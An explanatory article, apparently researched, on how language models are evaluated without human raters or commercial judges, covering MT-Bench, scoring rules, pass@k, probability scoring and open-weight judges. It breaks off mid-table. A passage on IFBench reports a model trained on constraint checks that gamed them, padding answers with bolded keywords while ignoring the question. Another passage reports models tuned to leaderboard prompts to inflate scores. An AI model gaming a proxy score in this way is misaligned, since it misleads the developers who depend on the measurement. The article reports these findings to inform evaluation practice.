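# Automated evaluation of language models without human raters or commercial models

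## Why evaluation usually needs human raters or a commercial model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Evaluating a model means measuring how good its answers are, usually by comparing them with those of another model or an earlier version of itself. Developers do this before a release, and many times during training to check whether a change in the data or method has helped.

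A short program can grade multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems by comparing the output with an answer key, but much of what people ask of a chat assistant has no key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked models to write an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and then to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can check the first letters but not whether the post is engaging, and no key could list the thousands of quite different posts that would be acceptable. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which is little help when two good answers can have no wording in common.

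Scores on tests with an answer key are also a poor guide to how well a model answers open-ended questions. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta with no training in conversation, with Vicuna-7B, a smaller model they had made by training a LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-7B scored 37.3. On open-ended questions, marked out of ten, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Vicuna-7B scored 5.95. OpenAI's GPT-4 marked the open-ended answers, so the comparison relies on using a language model as a judge, the method the paper set out to justify. Still, the gap is large and reverses the exam ranking.

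Someone or something therefore has to read the answers. Developers usually use human raters or a second language model acting as a judge. The judge has mostly been a commercial model, which customers can use only through its owner's paid service. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. If the developer also publishes the data and the training code, the model is fully open.

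### Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

Raters may be employees, contractors or members of the public. The best-known public source of their votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Because visitors write their own prompts, the votes cover uses that a test designer might never think of. But a ranking applies only to the exact version of a model that visitors saw. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the released one ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4o on the site, and the site changed its policies in response.

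Zheng and colleagues, who also built Chatbot Arena, argued early on for using a commercial model as a judge. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math, coding and roleplay. Six models answered all of them. The researchers recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who each compared answers to at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. They also gave GPT-4 the same pairs and told it to pick the better answer or declare a tie. They submitted each pair twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same answer both times.

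Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of comparisons, and the raters agreed with one another on 81%. On 3,000 votes sampled from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's agreement rate was 87%. If GPT-4 disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with one another, developers have some reason to avoid the cost of human raters. Later work took this argument from the paper.

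The 85% figure counts only 859 of 1,343 votes, because it leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict flipped with the order of the answers. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with raters 66% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 63% of the time on one of the two turns and 67% on the other. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Many of the pairs were lopsided, since the models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

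When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers also showed them its reasoning. Raters found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something the raters had missed, or its explanations may just have been persuasive; the results are consistent with both.

The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of models, since six models make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Zheng and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 score each answer on its own. With ties left out, the preferences implied by those scores matched the raters' votes about as well as GPT-4's pairwise verdicts did. They warned that the scores would probably shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed.

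### Measures of agreement and rank

A pairwise comparison is a verdict on which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which a rater or judge prefers its answer to that of a fixed reference model. (Zheng and colleagues use the term for an average over all opponents.) Human agreement is the share of comparisons on which a judge and a rater give the same verdict.

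Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two parties who both flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a rater agree on 65% of comparisons, with no ties, and each picks the first answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first answer in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both pick the second in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the same assumption of balanced choices, the MT-Bench agreement rates of 85% and 81% would become 0.70 and 0.62. But if the judge and rater each picked the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement would rise to 0.68, and the same 65% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

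Developers often care more about how models rank than about single verdicts. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same models match, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. With n models and no tied ranks, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A high value is easy to get with only a few models. For example, if raters and a judge rank five models identically except for swapping two adjacent ones, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

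An automated judge can rank two models correctly even if it often disagrees with human raters on individual prompts. Suppose raters would prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a judge matches them on 65% of prompts, with its errors falling at random. The judge will pick A on 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of prompts, which shrinks A's lead from 20 points to 6. A developer would then need about 1,100 prompts for the lead to be two standard errors above zero, compared with about 100 using the raters' verdicts. If the errors aren't random and the judge favors A for some reason unrelated to quality, adding prompts won't remove the bias and will make the wrong result look more certain.

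Win rates are hard to compare when models have faced different opponents, as on Chatbot Arena. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives each model a single strength and assumes that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put these strengths on a more readable scale, with s = 10^(R/400) for a rating R. A lead of 100 points means an expected win in 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from different leaderboards are not comparable. Bradley–Terry also cannot represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which can happen when one model is strong at code and another at prose.

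### What keeps open-weight developers from either instrument

Human raters are expensive and slow. A team that wants to compare twelve training versions with a reference model on both turns of MT-Bench needs 1,920 comparisons, or three times as many if three people judge each pair. The MT-Bench study needed 58 skilled people to collect about 3,000 votes on a fixed set of six models. A team in the middle of training would have to recruit raters again for the next batch of versions.

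A commercial judge is quicker and cheaper than human raters, though the cost still grows with every model, prompt and repetition. The three best-known providers also restrict customers who build rival models. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, a later edition took effect on January 1, 2026, so developers should check the clause in that edition. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit access "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it. Those terms date from March 23, 2026, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October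 21.

None of these documents has a clause on grading another model's answers, so it is open to dispute how far their restrictions apply to judging. On a narrow reading, developing a model means training it, so using a judge only to measure a finished model is not development. On a wide reading, development also includes choosing between candidate versions, and that choice is based on the judge's verdicts. In practice, measurement and development are hard to separate. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to score three versions of Vicuna-7B trained on different amounts of conversation, and found almost no difference between them (5.95, 6.04 and 6.00). These scores measure finished models, but a developer could also use them to decide how much data to train on next time.

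Some companies' terms support the wide reading more than others. OpenAI restricts the use of Output, and a verdict is certainly Output. Anthropic and Google restrict the use of the service itself, whatever it produces. Anthropic's contract also states that the word "including" does not limit what comes before it, so training is only one example of building a competitor. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train sentiment analyzers, content categorizers and similar tools on Claude's answers, but prohibits training general-purpose chatbots on them. It does not address the case in which Claude only scores answers and no model learns from the scores.

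The restrictions apply more clearly to a developer who trains a model on the verdicts. A chat model that learns from a commercial judge's preferences is close to the typical case for all three clauses. It is less clear whether they cover a separate judge trained on such verdicts. OpenAI exempts models that mainly classify or organize data, which might include a judge, but only if the customer does not distribute them. A developer who publishes the judge's weights would lose the exemption and would then have to argue that a judge does not compete with OpenAI's products.

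A developer who is fairly sure of the narrow reading may still not want to build a test routine on it, because the consequences of a breach can be serious. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes to be in breach, and a customer who breaches OpenAI's restrictions is exposed to claims for indirect losses that the contract otherwise excludes.

Developers in some places can't use these commercial models at all, because all three companies limit their services to listed countries or regions. Anthropic may also ask customers to verify their identity. A company can restrict a model to organizations that apply and pass a review, which prevents other developers from repeating an evaluation that used it. Google may review applications that run with weaker safety filters, which could hinder developers who want a judge to grade answers to harmful requests. Outside Europe, Google also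 uses what customers send through its free quota to improve its own products, and human reviewers may read it. A developer who evaluates an unreleased model this way is therefore giving the model's answers to a competitor.

Even a rich developer in a supported country has the problem that a commercial judge can change. The owner can replace the model behind a name or withdraw it. OpenAI reserves the right to update its services and promises notice only of updates that materially reduce what they can do, so an update that shifts which answers a judge favors may go unannounced. In 2023 GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39 out of ten on MT-Bench. If a later judge gives a new model 6.8, the new model may be better than Vicuna-13B, or the later judge may simply give higher scores. Someone who kept Vicuna's answers can have the new judge score them, but nobody can check the 6.39 once the original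 judge is gone. A developer who keeps the weights of an open-weight judge, along with the prompt and settings, can run the same test years later.

Needing human raters and needing a commercial model are thus separate problems, and a method may solve only one of them. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 system that simulates raters by prompting commercial models, removes the need for people while a developer is experimenting but still requires a commercial service. Hiring raters removes the need for a commercial model but requires people. A program that checks whether every sentence starts with A needs neither, but programs can check only a narrow range of things. An open-weight judge also runs without either, but its developers may have trained it on GPT-4's verdicts, which again raises the question of terms of service, and showing that it follows human preferences requires comparisons that people made.

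## Scoring by program and by probability, with no judge

A program can grade an answer if the task allows correctness to be checked mechanically. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that developers resort to such tasks because people can word the same idea in many ways, and the best tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being evaluated. Developers therefore ask for something narrow, such as a number, a letter or a function that has to run. They can also ignore what the model writes and look at the probabilities it assigns to text.

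### Exact answers

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, each with a single number as its answer. To score a model, a program puts each question into a prompt, often after a few solved examples, and the model writes out a solution. The program then uses a rule to extract the final answer from the text and compares it with the correct one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a typical version, in which the prompt asks for the final answer in a box. The extractor takes the box's contents or, failing that, searches for phrases such as "the correct answer is B". The program tidies up the extracted answer and compares it with the reference answer and any listed synonyms. If the extractor finds no answer, the model gets no credit.

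The rule for extracting an answer from a model's output can affect the score more than the choice of model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and scored the same outputs with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, and a looser rule based on phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. The length limit also affects the score. A limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer cut off 59% of the answers and gave 51.55%, while a limit of 1,024 tokens gave 93.18%. With thinking mode on and a 256-token limit, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

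In an audit of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.3% when the program required an exact match and 80.0% when it accepted a matching prefix. A developer who gets a surprisingly low score should therefore read some of the outputs before blaming the model. The scoring method can also exaggerate how much a slight rewording of the prompt hurts a model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried twelve prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks, and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid answer matching and to scoring by probability.

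Some developers have a language model extract the answer from each response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to find the answer letter, with pattern matching as a fallback, and obtained a valid answer from 99.9% of responses. GPT-4o-mini is a commercial model, but an open-weight model could probably do such a simple job.

### Unit tests for code

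Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so developers run the code instead of comparing it with a reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the function, and a program runs it on an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The function must pass all of them. Generated code can do damage, so the researchers ran it in a sandbox that protected the host machine and blocked most network connections. Developers score agents similarly, by checking the results an agent leaves behind.

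A model that samples its answers at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The developer generates n attempts at a problem, counts the c that pass, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts pass. For k = 1 the result is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 it is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A tempting shortcut is to raise the failure rate to the power k, which here gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. That is too low on average, because it allows the same failed attempt to be drawn more than once. The benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

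Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. The first figure is relevant to someone who asks once and uses the answer, and the second to someone who can test every attempt.

The score also depends on the tests, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out. A function can pass eight tests and still be wrong or unreadable. HumanEval also has only 164 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a gain of three points may be due to chance.

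### Checks of stated constraints

Programs can also check part of an open-ended answer. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing 25 types of checkable instructions. A prompt may ask for more than 400 words, no commas, or an answer entirely in JSON. A short function checks each instruction.

Even these checks can misjudge an answer. If the prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make the check fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score beside the strict one. The loose check tests eight versions of each answer, with different combinations of the formatting marks, first line and last line removed, and passes the answer if any version complies. But removing a line can also let an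 answer pass when it was too long. GPT-4 met every instruction on 76.9% of prompts under the strict rule and 79.3% under the loose one.

By 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In response, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint.

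Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a model on such checks. They took an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and rewarded it whenever its answers passed. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a judge, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also required at least 972 words and several unrelated keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned the flowers.

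This is over-optimization, which means training so hard against a proxy score that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The researchers reduced it by adding a reward model, a model trained on preferences to give each answer a single number. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but IFEval dropped to 86.1 and IFBench to 30. A developer who trains a model against a constraint score needs another measure of its quality.

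### Ranking options by probability

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can use these to measure how likely the model finds a given answer, without having it write anything. The program joins the question to the answer, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads off the probability of each token of the answer given everything before it. It then adds up the logarithms:

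log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

It repeats this for every option in a multiple-choice question and takes the option with the highest total as the model's choice. This method doesn't require extracting an answer from the model's output or setting a length limit.

Longer answers are at a disadvantage, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.5, and another is four tokens with probability 0.7 each. The totals are −0.69 and −1.43, so the short option scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.36, so the long option scores higher. Other rules divide by characters or bytes. Another compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which helps when the right option is an unusual phrase. *OLMES*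 (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Whirlpool bath" against "Bathtub".

A cloze prompt leaves out the options, and the program scores the text of each answer in turn. A prompt can instead list the options with letters, so that the program scores only the letters. Weak models need the cloze format. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model, on the science exam ARC-Easy. It scored 72.4% with cloze prompts but 26.5% with letters, which is about chance. The low score came from the letter format, since the model could answer many of the questions with cloze prompts. Gu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from Ai2 learned the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens of training. Strong models do better with letters. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on the harder ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze prompts.

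Scoring by probability suits base models and small trial runs because the text these models write may not be worth scoring. A base model has not learned to follow instructions and may answer a question with more questions. If two small models both write nonsense, a judge or rater can hardly say which is better, but one model may still give the right answer a higher probability. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, so the method is easier to use with open-weight models.

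### Bits per byte

Developers can also do without questions altogether and measure how well a model predicts text that they kept out of its training data. The total of the log probabilities depends on how the model divides text into tokens, which differs between models, so they divide it by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −(1 / number of bytes) × Σ log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

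If a model's log probabilities for a 1,000-byte document add up to −870 bits, it scores 0.87 bits per byte. Lower is better. This score changes smoothly during training, whereas a math score can stay near zero for a long time. But a model that imitates web pages well may be a poor assistant until someone trains it further.

### Separating models from noise

A developer choosing between training datasets usually can't afford to train a large model on each. Instead, they train small models and assume that the dataset that produces the better small model will also produce the better large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at Ai2 with models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets. They measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order, which would be 50% by guessing.

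They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a single model's scores across its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by their mean. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither measure alone was much use for predicting it.

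The researchers then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answers. The table gives some of their results. The ratios are for 1-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy is for 150-million-parameter models used to predict the ranking of the larger ones.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
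|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MBPP (Python code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Models this small solve almost no math problems, so choosing a dataset by their GSM8K accuracy is no better than chance. Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks, but on the reading test SQuAD it raised the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 7.6% to 27.8%. TriviaQA's usual score has the best ratio in the table but only middling decision accuracy, so a high ratio does not guarantee accurate decisions.

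Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints takes little extra compute, and it added 2.4 points to decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks. A benchmark can also improve with fewer questions. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full exam, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

### The Evaluation Harness and OLMES

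Two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable because the evaluations may use different settings. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 60.2 on ARC-Challenge on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used cloze prompts, and 78.6 in Meta's own report, which used answer letters. Llama 2 13B was less than a point behind on the leaderboard, at 59.4, but 11 points behind with answer letters.

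The Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program built by Biderman and colleagues, specifies each benchmark's dataset, prompt wording, answer options, metric and version number in a file. Anyone with the file and the same version of the program can repeat the test. The program also reports a standard error by default and can save every output for inspection. Users can change the default settings and choose their own benchmarks.

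OLMES is a standard rather than a program, and it leaves fewer choices open. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, it specifies the prompt, five hand-picked examples and the rule for adjusting for answer length. Each model is tested in both formats and keeps its better score, so that weak and strong models can be compared. Ai2 followed the standard for its own base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

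On MMLU, the Harness's developers average over all 14,042 questions, while OLMES averages the scores of the 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues write that this choice can shift results by several points, but Gu and colleagues saw little difference. Neither the Harness nor OLMES specifies which software runs the model, which can also affect scores. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs.

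### Why word overlap fails for open answers

BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by the words and short word sequences it shares with a reference text. BLEU mainly measures how much of the answer appears in the reference, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer.

Suppose the reference is "The medicine is safe for children." Scoring by word overlap gives nearly full marks to "The medicine is not safe for children", which contradicts the reference but contains every word of it. The correct answer "Kids can take this drug without risk" gets zero because it shares no words with the reference.

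Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in code. When they calculated BLEU scores for Codex's solutions to HumanEval problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. For code, unit tests offer an alternative to BLEU.

### Contamination, wrong keys and saturation

A public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. The model may then reproduce memorized answers that it could not have worked out. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason. Codex was trained on code from GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, and another benchmark had reused some of those problems. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so this protection no longer applies to newer models. Outsiders can at least search a fully open model's training data for test questions.

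A developer can also inflate a score without using any test questions. Developers have used IFEval's constraint types to create training data, and Biderman and colleagues report that people tuned models to the exact separators used in Hugging Face's leaderboard prompts. New tests help for a while. For IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues combined new constraints with unpublished user prompts, but that benchmark is now public too.

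Answer keys contain mistakes. Heineman and colleagues cite a review of MMLU that found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 of its 57 subjects. Ten of those were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so a low ratio is only weak evidence of a faulty key. Keys can also omit acceptable answers. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a judge reviewed answers that image-question benchmarks had marked wrong. On one of them, ST-VQA, the judge accepted 47.7% of InternVL3's supposed errors.

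These mistakes matter more as models improve. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. Near that score the benchmark is saturated, and small differences are weak evidence of ability.

Much of what people want can't be checked in any of these ways. Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear. Newer benchmarks go further but no longer score by program alone. *LIFT* (2026), a paper on constraints, describes ComplexBench, which has 1,150 human-written instructions and scores responses with a mixture of rules and GPT-4.

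### Predicting human preferences

The best result in 2024 came from *MixEval*, a benchmark that selects questions from existing benchmarks to resemble what people ask. Its scores correlated about 10% more closely with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings than those of any other benchmark in the comparison. But by default GPT-3.5 read and graded the answers, so the scoring was not done purely by program.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that each category of human evaluation it examined correlated, positively or negatively, with some benchmarks. Several MMLU subjects, including nutrition and sociology, were among the best predictors. But the study covered only four models, all from the Llama 2 family. There are only 24 ways to rank four models, so a benchmark unrelated to human preferences would still have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the raters' order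 exactly.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) uses a broader set of 31 models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. It compares ordinary accuracy with other scoring schemes borrowed from education. In one, the program flags a wrong answer and lets the model try again. On a question with four options, a correct first answer earns 1 point, a correct second answer 2/3 and a correct third answer 1/3. This scheme matched the Arena's ranking better than plain accuracy did, and was often the best match of all the schemes, though the extra turns take more compute. Its advantage was larger for math and expert questions than for creative writing. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2, so a score that ranks them well may still fail to separate two versions of the same model.

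## Prompting an open-weight model to compare answers

Any model that follows instructions can act as a judge without further training. The developer puts a user's prompt and two answers into a new prompt, asks which answer is better, and runs a program that turns the reply into a number. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program of the same name that carries out these steps with whatever judge the developer chooses.

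### One judging run, from prompts to win rate

A run starts from a set of prompts. JudgeArena includes MT-Bench and three larger sets. AlpacaEval has 805 single instructions, Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts taken from Chatbot Arena conversations, and m-Arena-Hard is a machine translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages. JudgeArena can also draw a smaller sample for a quick check.

The judge compares two answers to each prompt. One comes from the reference model and is usually included in the benchmark. AlpacaEval's reference answers come from a 2023 preview version of GPT-4, so a developer can compare a model with GPT-4 without access to GPT-4. The model under test generates the other answer, which the program saves for later runs with other judges. If that model writes out its reasoning first, the program can delete the reasoning so that the judge receives only the final answer.

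The judge receives a short system message that warns it against common biases, then the prompt and the two answers, labeled A and B. By default it replies with a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. The program finds the two scores in the reply and calculates

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

Suppose A gets 5 and B gets 8. The difference is 3, the exponent is −0.9, and the result is 1 / (1 + 0.407), or about 0.71. Equal scores give 0.5, and the widest possible gap, 0 for A and 10 for B, gives 0.95. The constant 0.3 is the sharpness. If it were 1, scores of 5 and 8 would give 0.95. The result has the form of a probability, but the formula does not ensure that raters would choose B 71% of the time.

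The program can also submit each pair in both orders, as in the MT-Bench study, to offset any preference for one position. If B leads by 8 to 5 in one order and the scores are level in the other, the average preference for B is about 0.61. Using both orders doubles the number of judge calls, so JudgeArena also offers a mode with a single fixed order.

To calculate a win rate, developers have to decide how to count ties and replies that the program can't read. Lushtaku and colleagues report a win rate of 0.143 for an example run of 30 prompts, in which a model won 3, lost 23 and tied 2, and 2 verdicts were missing. That rate equals (3 + 2 × 0.5) / 28, so each tie counted as half a win and missing verdicts were excluded. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, shows a run with 3 wins, 6 losses and 1 tie on its software page for *JudgeArena* version 0.1.0. The win rate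 there is 30%, which gives no credit for the tie. In that run EuroLLM-9B beat GPT-4, but it won only 9% of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4 when Lushtaku and colleagues tested it with another judge. Such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the page is more useful as an example of the output format than as evidence about the models.

JudgeArena saves the command, the settings, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of the judge's prompt with every result. Someone else can then check whether two runs used the same prompt. JudgeArena replaces the benchmarks' judge prompts with its own, so its win rates are not comparable with those on the benchmarks' leaderboards.

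### Five ways to ask for a verdict

JudgeArena's default prompt comes from *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025), which compared five output formats.

| Format | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Letter | The letter of the better answer |
| Graded scale | One of five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better" |
| Single preference | A number from 0 (A is better) to 1 (B is better) |
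| Two scores | A score from 0 to 10 for each answer |
| Multiple criteria | Scores for conciseness, clarity, adherence to the prompt, comprehensiveness and style, which the program averages |

A letter is the easiest reply to parse, but it can't show a tie or a narrow win. The other formats can show both, but they need more complicated instructions, which a small model may fail to follow.

The researchers combined each of the five formats with four yes-or-no choices, which made 5 × 2⁴ = 80 prompts. A prompt could include a worked example, and it could ask the judge to do any of three things: write its own answer to the user's question first, explain its preference before giving it, or reply in JSON, a structured data format. They tried every prompt with seven open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, at four temperatures (settings for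 how randomly a model picks its words). They also either showed the answers in one order or averaged the results from both orders, for a total of 80 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 4,480 judges.

### A search that drops weak judges early

Salinas and colleagues tested the judges using published votes from Chatbot Arena. Many visitors type prompts like "say hello", which reveal little about a model, so the researchers had a small Llama model rate the prompts and kept the specific and demanding ones. This left 6,548 comparisons. They used 3,548 for the search and reserved 3,000 for a final test.

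The search tested all 4,480 judges on 400 comparisons, the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 of those on all 3,548. This took about 4.7 million verdicts, compared with 15.9 million for running every judge on every comparison. Judges were ranked on both agreement with humans and running cost. The top group contained every judge for which no other judge was both cheaper and agreed more with humans. The procedure then set that group aside and repeated the test on the rest to find the next group.

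The researchers then looked at which settings were common among the 100 judges that agreed most with humans after the first round. The choice of model mattered most, and larger models were generally better. The output format mattered almost as much. Asking for two scores worked best for both small and large models, though small models were more sensitive to the format. Low temperatures and averaging over both orders of the answers also helped, while using JSON made little difference.

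Asking the judge to explain its verdict before giving it lowered agreement, as did asking it to write its own answer to the question. This is surprising because writing out intermediate steps usually helps models with reasoning tasks, and Arena-Hard's prompt has the judge write an answer first. The seven models date from 2024, before open-weight models commonly had long reasoning modes, and Salinas and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for models that reason.

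Adding a worked example to the prompt helped large judge models but hurt small ones. However, the example in the study's sample prompt gives the square root of 81 as 81, and a correct example might have worked better. The graded scale may also have been tested unfairly, because its sample prompt lists one set of labels and defines a slightly different set. It also describes both "slightly better" and "much better" for answer B as "significantly better". Anyone copying these prompts should fix the errors and rerun the comparison.

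On the 3,000 reserved comparisons, the best judge under 10 billion parameters agreed with raters 45% of the time, the best medium-sized judge 47% and the best large one 49%. Raters could also declare a tie, so guessing among the three outcomes gives 33%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with Arena-Hard's prompt reached 50%. Standard errors are about one point, so the best large open-weight judge and GPT-4o mini are statistically indistinguishable.

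A rule that always prefers the longer answer scored 42% on the same comparisons. With the default prompt, Qwen2.5 judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did not beat this rule. A developer who wants to use a very small judge should first compare it with the length rule, since it doesn't require running a model. The rule scores 60% on an older set of human-labeled pairs from PandaLM, where GPT-4 scores 67% and the tuned judges score 67%, 78% and 76%. A judge's agreement rate therefore means little without the length rule's score on the same data.

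### Why human agreement needs fewer labels

The search used human agreement instead of Spearman correlation. To justify this choice, Salinas and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen2.5 with one prompt and calculated each measure from 6,500 verdicts. The figures after ± are standard deviations over repeated draws.

| Judge size (parameters) | Human agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.36 ± 0.006 | 0.09 ± 0.19 |
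| 1.5 billion | 0.37 ± 0.006 | 0.33 ± 0.14 |
| 3 billion | 0.42 ± 0.006 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |
| 7 billion | 0.45 ± 0.006 | 0.83 ± 0.08 |
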